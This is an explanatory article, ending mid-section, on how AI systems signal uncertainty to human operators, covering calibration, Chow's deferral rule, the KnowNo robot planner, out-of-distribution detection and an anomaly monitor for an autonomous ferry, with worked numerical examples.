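# How AI systems signal doubt to their operators, and how operators learn what a system cannot do

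## What a machine can signal and what an operator has to learn

Some AI systems hand a case to a person when they are likely to get it wrong. Mail sorting is an old example. A machine photographs the address on each item and tries to read it. If it can't, the picture goes to an office in Salt Lake City, where an employee works out where the item should go. The United States Postal Service (USPS) has run that office since 1994. According to USPS's *The Postal Service’s digital detectives are marking a milestone* (2024), its machines can now read about 99 percent of addresses, up from fewer than half in the 1990s, but the office still receives about 2.3 million pictures a day.

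Researchers call this handover deferral. The person who takes over is the operator, meaning whoever uses or supervises the system and can accept, correct or override what it does. Deferral is easier when the task can wait, as a letter can, than when the operator has only a few seconds to respond. It doesn't help when the machine misreads a letter without any sign of trouble, because the letter goes to the wrong town before anyone has looked at it.

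### What the doubt can be about

A machine that has learned from thousands of handwritten 1s and 7s can still be unsure which of the two a particular digit is. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021), a survey of models that can decline to answer, points out that more training data often won't resolve such a case, because the input lacks the information that would settle it. Statisticians call this kind of doubt aleatoric uncertainty, from the Latin for dice.

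Now suppose that the writer grew up in Germany, where many people write the 1 with a long upstroke, and that the machine has learned from only a few dozen German envelopes. Its confidence is low again, but this time a few thousand more of them would fix the problem. *Rapid Trust Calibration through Interpretable and Uncertainty-Aware AI* (Tomsett, Preece and colleagues, 2020) uses the standard term epistemic uncertainty for doubt that comes from a lack of knowledge and shrinks with more data.

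A novel input is one unlike the data the system learned from ("out-of-distribution" in the technical literature), such as an address in Thai script for a machine trained only on the Latin alphabet. Hendrickx and colleagues list the usual causes: no training set covers every situation, sensors break, the world changes after training, and people sometimes design inputs to fool the machine.

Researchers draw these lines in different places. Tomsett and colleagues count novel inputs as a case of epistemic uncertainty, which is reasonable, since training on Thai addresses would help. *Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) counts inputs that are merely rare as novel. The distinction between thin data and a novel input still matters to an operator, because a guess from thin data is weak evidence, whereas the machine's best guess at the Thai envelope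 is a meaningless string of Latin letters.

The easiest signal to produce covers only some kinds of doubt. An ordinary classifier learns where to draw the line between its options, but not what inputs in general look like. Hendrickx and colleagues explain that it can therefore flag a close call but has no basis for flagging a novel input.

A toy example shows how badly this can go. Suppose a sorter separates letters from parcels by thickness alone, and its developers trained it on letters up to 2 cm thick and parcels of 4 to 6 cm. For an item *t* centimeters thick, it has learned to compute the probability of a parcel as

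$$P(\text{parcel}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2(t-3)}}$$

The formula gives an item 3 cm thick, right on the dividing line, a 50% probability of being a parcel. At 4 cm the probability is 88%, and at 5 cm it is 98%. If a cat 20 cm thick walks onto the belt, the formula classifies it as a parcel, with a probability that rounds to 100% on any display. The formula is working as designed, because its confidence grows with distance from the dividing line and the cat is 17 cm past it.

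Real networks can behave in the same way. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, studied a very common type of neural network whose output consists of straight-line pieces. The outermost pieces run on forever, so the score of one option usually keeps climbing as an input moves away from everything in the training data, and the confidence climbs with it. The same authors found that a different training method brought the confidence down on far-off images, at little cost in accuracy. That training reduces the effect but leaves its cause in place, which is the straight-line form of the network itself, and it is meant for inputs with a limited range, such as images, where a pixel can get no brighter than white. So nobody should take high confidence alone as a sign that an input is familiar. (Separate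 detectors for novel inputs exist, with troubles of their own.)

### Confidence and calibration

Confidence, as used so far, is the probability a system assigns to its own output being correct. It is useful only if it is roughly accurate. A system is well calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of 100 predictions, each with a confidence of 0.8, of which 80 should be correct.

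The usual yardstick is the expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, researchers sort a system's answers into groups of similar confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, with larger groups counting for more:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

*M* is the number of groups, |*B*ₘ| is the number of answers in group *m*, *n* is the total number of answers, and acc and conf are the group's accuracy and average confidence. The following example uses an invented address reader that gave 1,000 answers at three levels of confidence.

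| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 600 | 510 | 85% | 0.10 | 0.060 |
| 80% | 300 | 225 | 75% | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| 60% | 100 | 60 | 60% | 0 | 0 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.075. On average, the reader's confidence is off by 7.5 percentage points, and all of the error is overconfidence. The average doesn't show that the worst group is off by 10 points. For high-risk uses, Guo and colleagues suggest looking at that largest gap as well.

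A system can have a low ECE and still not help its operator find errors. Imagine a second reader that gets the same 795 addresses right and attaches a confidence of 79.5% to every answer. Its ECE is zero, but its scores don't help an operator find the 205 wrong answers. Calibration makes confidence match accuracy on average, but a useful signal also has to differ between right and wrong answers. Developers also normally measure ECE on test data drawn from the same source as the training data, so a good score doesn't guarantee reliable confidence on inputs like the cat.

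Guo and colleagues are well known for finding that the image and text classifiers of their day were much more overconfident than the smaller networks of a decade earlier, and that a simple correction with one adjustable number fixed most of the problem. Their finding no longer describes neural networks in general. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) reports that some newer families of image classifiers are both highly accurate and well calibrated.

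### When asking is worth it

If a machine's confidence can be trusted, how low it should fall before the machine refers a case to a person depends on how harmful an error would be and how disruptive it would be to interrupt someone. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues trace this idea to C. K. Chow's 1957 work, and the result is known as Chow's rule.

Start with an operator who is always right. Let an error cost 10 and a question cost 1, in whatever unit suits, and let *p* be the machine's confidence. If the machine answers by itself, it is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is 10 × (1 − *p*). If it asks, the cost is 1 and there is no error. Asking is the cheaper course when

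$$10 \times (1 - p) > 1, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p < 0.9$$

So the machine should ask when its confidence is below 90%. At 95% the expected cost of answering is only 0.5, and a question would waste the operator's time. At 80% the expected cost is 2, and asking is better. For other costs, the threshold is 1 minus the ratio of the cost of a question to the cost of an error. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses a ratio of 0.2, which gives a threshold of 80%, and points out that applying the rule only requires knowing which side of the threshold a case falls on, so it doesn't matter whether the true figure is 88% or 96%.

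Some errors are worse than others. The general rule in *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) is that the machine should ask whenever the expected loss from answering is at least the loss from asking. If a misdirected birthday card counts as a loss of 10, a misdirected court summons as 100, and a question as 1, the machine should ask about the card when it is less than 90% sure and about the summons when it is less than 99% sure. With only two options, even a random guess is right half the time, so asking is never worthwhile if the loss from a question is more than half the loss from an error.

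The rule treats the stated confidence as accurate, so overconfidence like that in the table above raises the total cost. At a threshold of 90%, the invented reader keeps its 600 answers at "95%" and sends the operator questions about the other 400. Of the answers it keeps, 90 are wrong, so the batch costs 900 for errors plus 400 for questions, or 1,300. If the 95% were accurate, only 30 would be wrong and the total would be 700. An operator who read all 1,000 addresses by hand would cost 1,000, so an overconfidence of ten points in one group has made the machine worse than no machine. Hendrickx and colleagues warn that Chow's rule assumes exact probabilities. When the confidence scores are only estimates, they recommend setting the threshold from error rates measured on real data.

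The operator can also make mistakes. If *q* is the operator's chance of being right on the case, asking has an expected loss of 1 for the question plus 10 × (1 − *q*) for the operator's possible error, so the machine should ask when *p* < *q* − 0.1. If the operator is right 95% of the time, the threshold falls from 90% to 85%. If the question itself adds no loss, the rule becomes the one in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026), which is to defer only if the human is at least as likely to be right as the machine.

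The chance that a person will do better than the machine varies from case to case. A postal worker who looks at the same smudged picture may do no better, in which case asking did not help. Deferring to a person helps when the person has something the machine lacks, such as a view of the whole envelope or experience with German handwriting.

The operator's accuracy also varies with the hour. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, whose specificity (the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared) was 82.74% in the early morning and 71.70% in the late morning. If we treat those figures loosely as the operator's accuracy and keep the costs at 10 and 1, the machine should ask when its confidence is below about 73% in the early morning and below about 62% in the late morning. Mou and colleagues built a system that makes this kind of adjustment by tracking whether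 the expert's recent answers were right. It beat the standard method on three tasks, though with simulated experts. A machine can learn how the expert is doing only from the cases it hands over, and only if somebody checks them afterwards.

### What the alert leaves to the operator

An alert is any signal meant to get the operator's attention. It is a hit if there is a real problem and a false alarm if there is not. A silent failure is an error the system makes without raising an alert.

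For the invented reader, the problem to detect is a wrong answer. It raises 400 alerts, of which 115 are hits, because its own answer would have been wrong, and 285 are false alarms. The 90 wrong answers it gives at "95%" are silent failures. Most of the alerts the operator checks therefore concern readings that were right, while 90 of the 205 errors go unreported. The share of false alarms rises further when real problems are rare. A higher threshold would not help, because to catch any of those 90 errors the machine would have to raise an alert for all 600 answers in that group, and so for every answer it gives.

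The operator's own knowledge of where the machine goes wrong can help. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) provides terms for this knowledge. A model's error boundary separates the inputs it gets right from those it gets wrong. It is easy to confuse with a decision boundary, which separates inputs that get one answer from inputs that get another. If a model reads digits, the line between the inputs it labels "1" and those it labels "7" is a decision boundary, and the error boundary lies where the model starts to mistake one digit for the other. An operator's mental model is their set of beliefs about what the system does and where its error boundary lies.

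Bansal and colleagues imagine a doctor who gets advice from a program that predicts which patients will return to hospital. The program might be wrong about older patients with high blood pressure and younger patients with low blood pressure. A doctor who believes it is wrong only about the older group will follow bad advice about some younger patients. A doctor who distrusts it for everyone over sixty will reject good advice. Appropriate reliance means following the system when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. The doctor's mental model of the program doesn't have to be in the program's terms. For example, a doctor may know that a patient doesn't take the prescribed tablets, which the hospital's records don't show.

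In the post office example, suppose that 45 of the 90 silent failures come from one bank, whose new window envelope cuts off the top of the last digit. The batch contains 60 of these envelopes, and the machine reads them all with 95% confidence. An operator who has noticed the pattern pulls out all 60 and reads them by hand. This costs 60 and prevents 45 errors that would have cost 450. The total cost of the batch falls from 1,300 to 910, which makes the machine worth having again without any change to its alerts.

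The reverse also happens, and a scenario from Tomsett and colleagues includes both cases. A military analyst uses an image classifier to watch for enemy vehicles. The classifier identifies one vehicle, and a display of its reasons shows that it relied on the camouflage pattern. The analyst doubts the answer, knowing that the enemy paints different vehicles in the same patterns. Later, a vehicle appears in a pattern that is new to both the classifier and the analyst. The analyst's knowledge doesn't help here, but the classifier should report high uncertainty if it has a working signal for novel inputs. Tomsett and colleagues had in mind soldiers who may first encounter an ally's system in the middle of an operation. These soldiers have had no chance to learn the system's error boundary, so they depend almost entirely on its alerts.

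## A household robot that asks when its instructions are ambiguous

Suppose someone tells a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal, and the metal one could start a fire. More training data wouldn't show the robot which bowl the person means, but the person can answer in a second. An ambiguous instruction is therefore one of the best reasons for a robot to defer to a person.

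In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) used the example of the two bowls to introduce KnowNo, a planner for robots that take instructions in ordinary language. Chow's rule requires the user to set a penalty for errors and another for questions. With KnowNo, the user chooses a success rate instead, and the robot asks for help as often as it must to meet that rate. Gadget's *We don’t know what we don’t know, but robots could* gives the example of a surgical robot, whose user would tolerate far fewer errors than the user of a robot that tidies a living room.

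### From an instruction to a question

KnowNo uses a large language model, the kind of text-predicting system behind ChatGPT. The model receives a text containing a list of the objects in view, the instruction and a few examples from other scenes. It writes four possible next actions, which KnowNo labels A to D. KnowNo adds a fifth, "an option not listed here", then has the model pick a letter and records the probability the model assigns to each one.

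The letters are all equally short, which keeps length from affecting the comparison. A language model can also compute the probability of a whole sentence, but every extra word multiplies that probability by a number below 1, so long sentences tend to score lower than short ones. "Put the plastic bowl in the microwave" might score lower than "Stop" just because it is longer.

Suppose the plastic bowl gets 0.45, the metal bowl 0.40, both bowls together 0.10 and the sink 0.05, with almost nothing for the fifth option. KnowNo keeps every option that reaches a cut-off. If the cut-off is 0.30, the plastic bowl and the metal bowl remain, so the robot asks which one to use. If only one option had remained, the robot would have carried it out without asking.

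Some instructions only look ambiguous. In another example from Gadget, a person mentions an apple and a dirty sponge, says "it is rotten", and asks the robot to dispose of it. The robot doesn't ask which one they mean, presumably because sponges don't rot.

### Where the cut-off comes from

The cut-off comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a model's scores into a set of options containing the right one at a chosen rate. It needs calibration examples, which here are scenes for which somebody has recorded the right action. ("Calibration" here means setting the cut-off, not matching confidence to accuracy.)

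With 19 such scenes, for example, we would note the probability that the model gave to the right action in each one and sort these probabilities from lowest to highest. If the lowest six are 0.04, 0.08, 0.21, 0.30, 0.38 and 0.42, the cut-off for a success rate of 80% is the fourth-lowest, 0.30.

To see why, add a new scene to make 20. If it comes from the same source as the others, its right action is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking. It misses the cut-off only if it lands in one of the bottom four places, and the chance of that is 4 in 20. So the right action makes the cut 80% of the time. In general, with *N* calibration scenes and an allowed failure rate of ε, the cut-off is the *k*-th lowest figure, where

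$$k = \lfloor (N+1)\,\varepsilon \rfloor$$

and the brackets mean rounding down. A stricter target makes *k* smaller and the cut-off lower, so more options survive and the robot asks more often. The table adds a second, clearer instruction for comparison.

| Target | Cut-off | Bowls (0.45, 0.40, 0.10, 0.05) | Clearer instruction (0.75, 0.20, 0.04, 0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.42 | 1 option, acts | 1 option, acts |
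| 80% | 0.30 | 2 options, asks | 1 option, acts |
| 90% | 0.08 | 3 options, asks | 2 options, asks |
| 95% | 0.04 | 4 options, asks | 3 options, asks |

The questions also get longer as the target rises. At 95%, the robot includes the sink as an option, though nobody wanted it. The highest target that 19 scenes can support is 95%, and a target of 99% needs at least 99 scenes.

The method's main attraction is that its ranking argument doesn't require the model's probabilities to be accurate. An overconfident model gives the right action a very low score in some calibration scenes. Those scores lower the cut-off, so the robot asks the user more questions.

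A small calibration set can still miss the target by chance. With 19 scenes and a target of 80%, the true rate for any one set is typically within about nine points of the target. Ren and colleagues used 400 scenes and added a margin so that a set had only a 1% chance of falling short. For a target of 85%, this means setting the cut-off as if the target were roughly 89%. Labeling the 400 scenes took them an hour and a half for single actions and about four hours for longer jobs.

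In a job with five independent steps, a robot that is right 85% of the time at each step gets all five right only 44% of the time. KnowNo therefore scores each calibration job by the lowest probability that the model gave to a right action at any step. A cut-off based on those scores makes the chosen rate apply to the whole job.

### How often it asked in 2023

The tests used PaLM 2, a Google language model now several generations old, so the help rates below are out of date. In a simulation, a robot arm moved blocks and bowls in response to vague instructions, such as to move "a few" blocks or to put one block "next to" a bowl when the person had a particular side in mind. The target was 85%, and with 200 trials per setting, KnowNo came closer to it overall than any of the alternatives.

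The most informative of these was Simple Set, which adds options, starting with the most probable, until their total probability passes the target. With a target of 80%, it would add the 0.20 option to the 0.75 one for the clearer instruction in the table and ask a needless question. KnowNo asked for help up to 24% less often than Simple Set in the more ambiguous simulated settings. A much simpler method, which had the model state whether it was certain, did well at some success levels but didn't let the user choose the level.

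Ren and colleagues then tested the methods on real robots. In 50 trials with each method, an arm sorted toy food by a simulated person's tastes, with a target of 75%. A wheeled robot also handled objects in an office kitchen, with a target of 85%. To make the comparison fair, they tuned Simple Set to choose right plans as often as KnowNo.

| Task | Method | Right plan | Task completed | Asked for help |
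|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food sorting | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| Food sorting | Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| Food sorting | No questions | 41% | 38% | never |
| Kitchen | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% of trials |
| Kitchen | Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 81% of trials |
| Kitchen | No questions | 62% | 51% | never |

The robot clearly did better when it could ask for help, and KnowNo achieved the same result as Simple Set while asking less. But in food sorting, the robot still needed help at least once in 92% of trials, compared with 100% for Simple Set, so a person would have had to stay nearby almost every time. The rate was high partly because the researchers filled the tests with ambiguous instructions, which should be less common in an ordinary kitchen.

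They also tried KnowNo with GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that favored the letters D and E whatever the options were. It still chose the right plan in 87% of the kitchen scenarios, which they ran without the physical robot. But it asked for help in 86% of them, compared with 67% for PaLM 2.

### What the success rate covers

KnowNo guarantees that the robot will complete at least the chosen share of tasks, on average, over new situations drawn from the same source as the calibration examples. The guarantee assumes that a person answers the robot's questions correctly, that the robot's list of objects is right, and that its arm can do what the plan requires.

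The robot can get 85% of requests right overall and still fail on more than half of the hard ones. This happens if four fifths of the requests are easy and it gets 95% of those right. The dangerous requests could be among the hard ones.

The failures also differ in whether the person has a chance to stop the robot. The person can do so when several options remain and the right one is missing. If a single wrong option remains, the robot fails silently, acting without asking and perhaps putting a metal bowl in the microwave. The guarantee limits the total of both kinds of failure but not the share that are silent.

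The assumption about the arm did not hold in the kitchen. KnowNo chose the right plan in 87% of trials, above its 85% target, but the robot completed only 76% of the tasks. Failures in physical execution accounted for the 11-point difference. A user who asked for 85% and judged the robot by its finished tasks would be disappointed.

No experiment tested the assumption that the person answers correctly, because Ren and colleagues had every question answered faithfully. As a rough estimate, if the robot asks in 67 of 100 tasks and the person gets one answer in ten wrong, up to 7 more tasks fail, which could lower a success rate of 85% to 78%.

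IEEE Spectrum's *Robot Knows the Right Question to Ask When It's Confused* describes a trial of an earlier robot at Brown University, in which people asked it aloud to fetch objects. The robot asked no questions for a third of the time, always asked for another third, and asked only when it judged a question necessary for the rest. Asking selectively was both the fastest and the most accurate approach, although the researchers had expected constant questions to give the best accuracy. Speech recognition garbled some of what people said (it heard "hand" for "yes", for example), so more questions led to more misunderstandings. A stricter success target, which brings more questions, might therefore improve a robot's success rate less in a real kitchen than the mathematics implies.

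The people in that trial also credited the robot with abilities it didn't have. Many identified objects by position, asking for "the spoon to the left of the bowl", for example, although the robot's language model did not account for such phrases. A robot may ask sensible questions about one kind of ambiguity and still miss another, and the users in this trial had no obvious way to tell.

### When the kitchen changes

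The condition about where the examples come from is the hardest to meet in a home. Ren and colleagues drew their calibration and test scenes from the same distribution, so their results don't cover cases where a family buys new bowls or a guest gives the instructions. They suggested that a robot could collect its calibration examples in the home where it will work, which would help until the home changed. Inputs unlike the calibration data are a larger problem at sea, where the next case takes place.

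Statisticians have two common remedies. One gives more weight to the calibration examples that resemble the new conditions, which works if somebody knows how the conditions have changed. The other, adaptive conformal inference, adjusts the cut-off after every outcome. With a target success rate of 80%, each success might raise the allowed failure rate by 0.2 points, and each miss might lower it by 0.8. These adjustments cancel out when there are four successes for every miss, so the long-run success rate settles near 80% even if conditions drift. This doesn't protect the first few tasks after a sudden change. The method also needs to register every miss, and when the robot acts alone on a wrong plan, that happens only if somebody reports the mistake.

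Researchers have kept working on both the planner and this problem. *CoFineLLM* (2025) scores a whole job by its worst step, as KnowNo does, but also trains the language model. *Learnable Conformal Prediction with Context-Aware Nonconformity Functions for Robotic Planning and Perception* (2025) replaces the fixed score with a learned one that depends on context. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates and Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction* (2025) addresses a problem specific to robots among people. When the robot's behavior changes, the people around it may behave differently too, so the old examples no longer apply. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) combines declining to decide with continual adaptation, for decision systems built on language models in general.

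### A second look at the object

KnowNo plans from a written list of objects and assumes the list is correct. If the robot's vision software has labeled the metal bowl as plastic, asking about the bowls won't help much. Science X's *Chimney or squirrel?* describes a worse hypothetical case, in which someone sends a robot for a defibrillator that is recorded in its memory as a fire extinguisher.

*Remember with Confidence* (Zhang, Gorlo and Carlone, 2026), published in June 2026, details an MIT system for finding and correcting such labels. *Clearing up a robot's fuzzy memory* (Zewe, 2026) announced the system that November. The system, UQ-DAAAM, extends an earlier one that builds a 3D map and attaches a written description to each object. A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, writes the descriptions. The earlier system used these descriptions without checking them.

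UQ-DAAAM has the model describe each object from three different views and measures how far the descriptions disagree. It converts each description into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that similar descriptions point in similar directions. For just two descriptions, and leaving out a tiny correction term, the uncertainty score is

$$u = \log\bigl[\gamma_1^2\,\gamma_2^2\,(1-c^2)\bigr], \qquad \gamma_i = e^{\,1-p_i}$$

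Here *c* is the similarity of the two descriptions, which is 1 if they mean the same, and *p* is the average probability that the model gave to the words it chose. A similarity of 0.95 gives 1 − *c*² ≈ 0.10, and a similarity of 0.3 gives 0.91. Lower word probabilities also increase the quantity inside the logarithm, which grows by a factor of 2.7 if *p* drops from 1 to 0.5 for one description.

When the score passes a threshold, the system selects up to two more views in which the object is large and central. It chooses from images the robot has already recorded, so the robot doesn't drive back for a better look. Thomas notes in *Ce robot du MIT compare plusieurs images pour corriger sa mémoire* that the team is still studying how to choose places to revisit. A language model then merges the descriptions, favoring the later views. In one case, guesses from the first three views included a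 security camera and a squirrel, but closer views showed a chimney.

Zhang and colleagues tested the system on 18,298 objects in recordings from an outdoor dataset. It flagged 6,324 of them, or about 35%, although the researchers had set the threshold so that only 20% of objects in separate calibration data would exceed it. The new scenes were perhaps harder than the calibration ones. Conformal prediction has the same weakness in a changing home, where new conditions may not match the calibration data.

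Extra views brought 92.3% of the flagged objects below the threshold, compared with 34.2% when the system chose objects by image quality and 5.6% when it chose them at random. Infobae reported the figure as about 92% of all the objects around the robot, but it covers only the flagged ones. When an object drops below the threshold, its descriptions agree better, but they can still be wrong. The gain in accuracy was smaller. Accuracy on questions about the scenes rose from 71.1% with the earlier system to 76.1%, and the average error in locating objects fell from about 42 meters to 38, though it grew from 53 to 59 meters in the longest category.

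Such a score would help a robot decide when to ask if wrong answers tend to get higher uncertainty than right ones. On three sets of questions about pictures, a randomly chosen wrong answer scored higher than a randomly chosen right one between 75% and 85% of the time, about as often as with an existing method called EigenScore. Zhang and colleagues claim their method gives the best results when the system declines to answer the questions it is most uncertain about, but EigenScore does better on all three sets in their table.

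UQ-DAAAM doesn't ask anyone for help, but it sometimes records uncertainty where an operator could read it. After five views of an animal sculpture, the stored description was "a giraffe or a horse". For a bicycle rack, the early views suggested a mailbox or a trash can, and a sharper image led the model to describe a phone booth with a sliding glass door. The uncertainty score fell from 0.891 to 0.822 even though the description was still wrong, and the robot's memory recorded a phone booth without listing an alternative.

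## A ship that meets something it was not trained on

A blue-and-white flag on a buoy means divers are in the water nearby. A helmsman who knows the flag slows down and keeps well clear. Collision-avoidance software for autonomous boats typically works from the positions and movements of objects, so it treats the buoy like any other small obstacle and may pass close to it, over the divers.

Christensen, Tufte and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation models on the bridge*, describe a system for such cases that they tried on a small research ferry in Norway. The software must first detect that the scene is unusual. It is then meant to alert an operator on shore and carry out a cautious maneuver until the operator takes control. KnowNo's kitchen robot could stand still until somebody answered it, but a boat can't always stop, and stopping in the wrong place can add to the danger.

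### Scoring an unfamiliar object

Take an invented classifier that labels objects on the water as boats, buoys or piers. One day its camera picks up a floating shipping container, which appears nowhere in its training pictures. The classifier still has to choose one of its three labels. It computes a raw score *z* for each label and converts the scores into probabilities:

$$P_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

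Suppose an ordinary boat gets raw scores of 9 for "boat", 4 for "buoy" and 2 for "pier", while the container gets 4, −1 and −3.

The simplest detector raises an alert when the highest probability is low. It misses the container, whose highest probability is 54.6 / 55.0, or 99.2%. The boat's is 8,103 / 8,165, also 99.2%. The two match because all three of the container's scores are exactly 5 lower than the boat's, and the formula depends only on the differences between an input's scores.

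The energy score uses the sum under the fraction line, which still contains the information that the division removes:

$$E = -\log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

The boat's energy is −log 8,165, or −9.0, and the container's is −log 55.0, or −4.0. A higher energy means a less familiar input, so a detector with a threshold of −6 would flag the container but not the boat.

Another method measures how far an input lies from the training data. On the way to its answer, a neural network computes a long list of intermediate numbers, called features. The Mahalanobis distance compares an input's features *f* with the average *μ* for a class, and allows for how much each feature normally varies:

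$$d = \sqrt{(f-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(f-\mu)}$$

Σ is a table of how the features vary, separately and together. If there are only two features and they vary independently, the formula just counts standard deviations. Say that boats average 10 on one feature and 4 on the other, with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5, and that the container has 12 and 6. It is 2 units off on both, but on the second feature that is four standard deviations:

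$$d = \sqrt{(2/2)^2 + (2/0.5)^2} = \sqrt{17} \approx 4.1$$

If the features follow a bell curve, about one boat in 5,000 lies that far out. The detector repeats the calculation for buoys and piers and keeps the smallest distance.

Developers can also train several models that differ in their random starting points or their design, and treat disagreement among them as a warning. Five models would all label the boat correctly because they were trained to. Their training did not determine how they should label a container, so three might answer "boat", one "buoy" and one "pier".

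### How the scores fail

The energy score fails when a raw score keeps climbing as inputs get stranger, as it does for the cat on the parcel belt. The sorter's formula is equivalent to a raw score of *t* − 3 for "parcel" and 3 − *t* for "letter". A parcel 5 cm thick has an energy of −2.0, while the 20 cm cat has −17. By this measure the cat is more familiar than any real parcel. Five sorters trained on the same items would probably also agree that it is a parcel. Distance does catch the cat, because it is 15 cm thicker than the average parcel and real parcels vary by only 1 cm either way.

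Distance has a different weakness, because the features may not capture what is new. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, a survey by Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), calls this the feature gap. Two objects can differ completely in meaning and still share a texture or a shape. A network trained only to tell buoys from boats may compute nearly the same features for a buoy with a diver's flag as for a buoy without one.

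All these methods can also raise alerts over harmless changes. Low sun or a camera that has slipped on its mount alters the whole image but may not change the correct course. Hodge and colleagues stress that a novel input isn't necessarily unsafe, and they criticize researchers who treat a detector's accuracy as a measure of safety.

Familiar objects can also make up a dangerous scene. A classifier may have learned from thousands of examples each of swimmers and ferries. A swimmer just ahead of a moving ferry is an emergency, but a detector that scores one object at a time will not flag it as novel.

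### How well detectors work now

Hodge and colleagues don't give a general success rate, and the studies they review suggest there isn't one. Averly and Chao compared five scores, including highest probability and energy, on image data. None was best on every dataset and model, though highest probability did best overall (the container above was a case built to fool it). Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested 20 methods and found that labeling errors in the training data made detection worse, in ways that were hard to predict. Many of the methods also failed to separate novel inputs from familiar ones the classifier had misclassified. This failure matters less to an operator than to a statistician, because both kinds of input are worth checking.

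The largest remaining problem is novel inputs that closely resemble familiar ones. An unusual buoy among buoys is much harder to detect than a container among boats, which is fairly easy. Fort and colleagues reported over 90% accuracy on such close cases with CLIP, a model that matches pictures to text, but they gave it the names of the unfamiliar classes, so someone had to know in advance what might turn up. Hodge and colleagues add that slight noise can make the performance of detectors built on large pretrained models collapse, and that ensembles of models are not yet good enough for most safety-critical uses in live operation. Outside image analysis, researchers lack standard tests for comparing methods.

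Each of these scores also covers only one input. A population, such as a hospital's patients, can change slowly without any single case looking odd, so engineers need to track the data as a whole.

### What triggers the alert

Christensen and colleagues score a description of the whole scene, which gets around the trouble with familiar objects. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, writes one sentence about what matters for navigation in the camera image. A second model converts the sentence into a vector, and the monitor measures its cosine similarity to the vectors of 1,000 ordinary scenes, much as UQ-DAAAM compares its descriptions. The anomaly score is

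$$s = 1 - \max_i \cos(e, e_i)$$

where *e* is the new vector and the *e*ᵢ are the stored ones. If the closest match to a sentence about a floating container has a similarity of 0.70, the score is 0.30. The threshold is 0.2375, so the monitor raises an alert. The researchers found that threshold by scoring each ordinary scene against the other 999 and taking the value that 95% of them stayed under, a ranking much like the one in conformal prediction.

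They tested the monitor on 100 ordinary pictures and 10 edited to include hazards, such as ice sheets, floating containers and a dock on fire. It flagged all 10 hazards and about 4% of the ordinary pictures. Detecting all 10 is encouraging but weak evidence, because a detector that catches 72% of hazards on average could plausibly do the same.

The monitor can check an image every one or two seconds, or 1,800 to 3,600 times an hour. At a false alarm rate of 4%, that is 72 to 144 false alarms an hour from one boat. Consecutive images look alike, so the alarms would probably come in clusters, and software could merge each cluster into one alert. Even so, an operator responsible for ten ferries could spend much of a shift dealing with false alarms.

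The monitor can also miss a hazard if GPT-4o's description leaves it out. If GPT-4o writes "a blue buoy ahead" when the buoy carries a diver's flag, the description resembles many ordinary ones and the monitor raises no alert. In a separate test by the same researchers, GPT-4o averaged only 0.35 out of 1 for recognizing the hazard in pictures with diver's flags. So the flag, which is one of the main reasons for building the system, may be among the hazards the system is most likely to miss.

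### Choosing a maneuver

After an alert, a program takes a single image from the forward camera and marks the water in it. It draws many short, straight paths from the bow and discards any that leave the water or pass too close to its edge in the picture. It keeps up to 15 well-spaced paths and prints a number at the end of each. The number 0 means holding position.

A vision-language model then receives the numbered picture. It must state what it sees, why that matters and what the boat should do, in at most 15 words each, then pick a number. It is instructed to prefer 0 if uncertain. It also reports a confidence between 0 and 1, but the selection rule doesn't use that figure. If the model takes too long or returns unreadable output, the boat holds position and the system notifies the operator.

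The boat follows the chosen path at 1 knot, half its normal speed, until the operator takes over or the alert clears. The program fixes the paths to positions on the water at the moment of the alert, so a slow answer doesn't shift them. The model can choose only from a short list of paths, which limits the damage from a bad answer. If the program has marked the water correctly, the model can't send the boat into a pier, but it can still send the boat over a diver.

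A system can also fall back gradually. *Risk-Aware Human-in-the-Loop Framework with Adaptive Intrusion Response for Autonomous Vehicles* (Wasif, Moore and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller that does this in a simulated car. To detect an attacker feeding the car false data, it applies the Mahalanobis distance to 72 readings from the car's laser scanner. It combines the result with two other signs of danger, the time left before a collision and any mismatch between planned and actual steering. As the combined risk rises, the controller mixes more of a cautious action, such as a lower speed, into the planned one, and a human can override both. When the attacker inserted a phantom obstacle 4 meters ahead, the car crashed or left the road in 11% of the attacks. A gradual response suits false alarms better than an all-or-nothing one, since a mild suspicion slows the car only a little. It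 wouldn't help much when a boat meets a diver's flag, because the boat needs to change course.

### Forty scenes in a harbor

Christensen and colleagues tested 21 models and settings from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on 40 harbor scenes, ten each of diver's flags, people overboard, fires and warning signs. The flags and people were real, and an image generator added the fires and signs. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may well be faster and more accurate.

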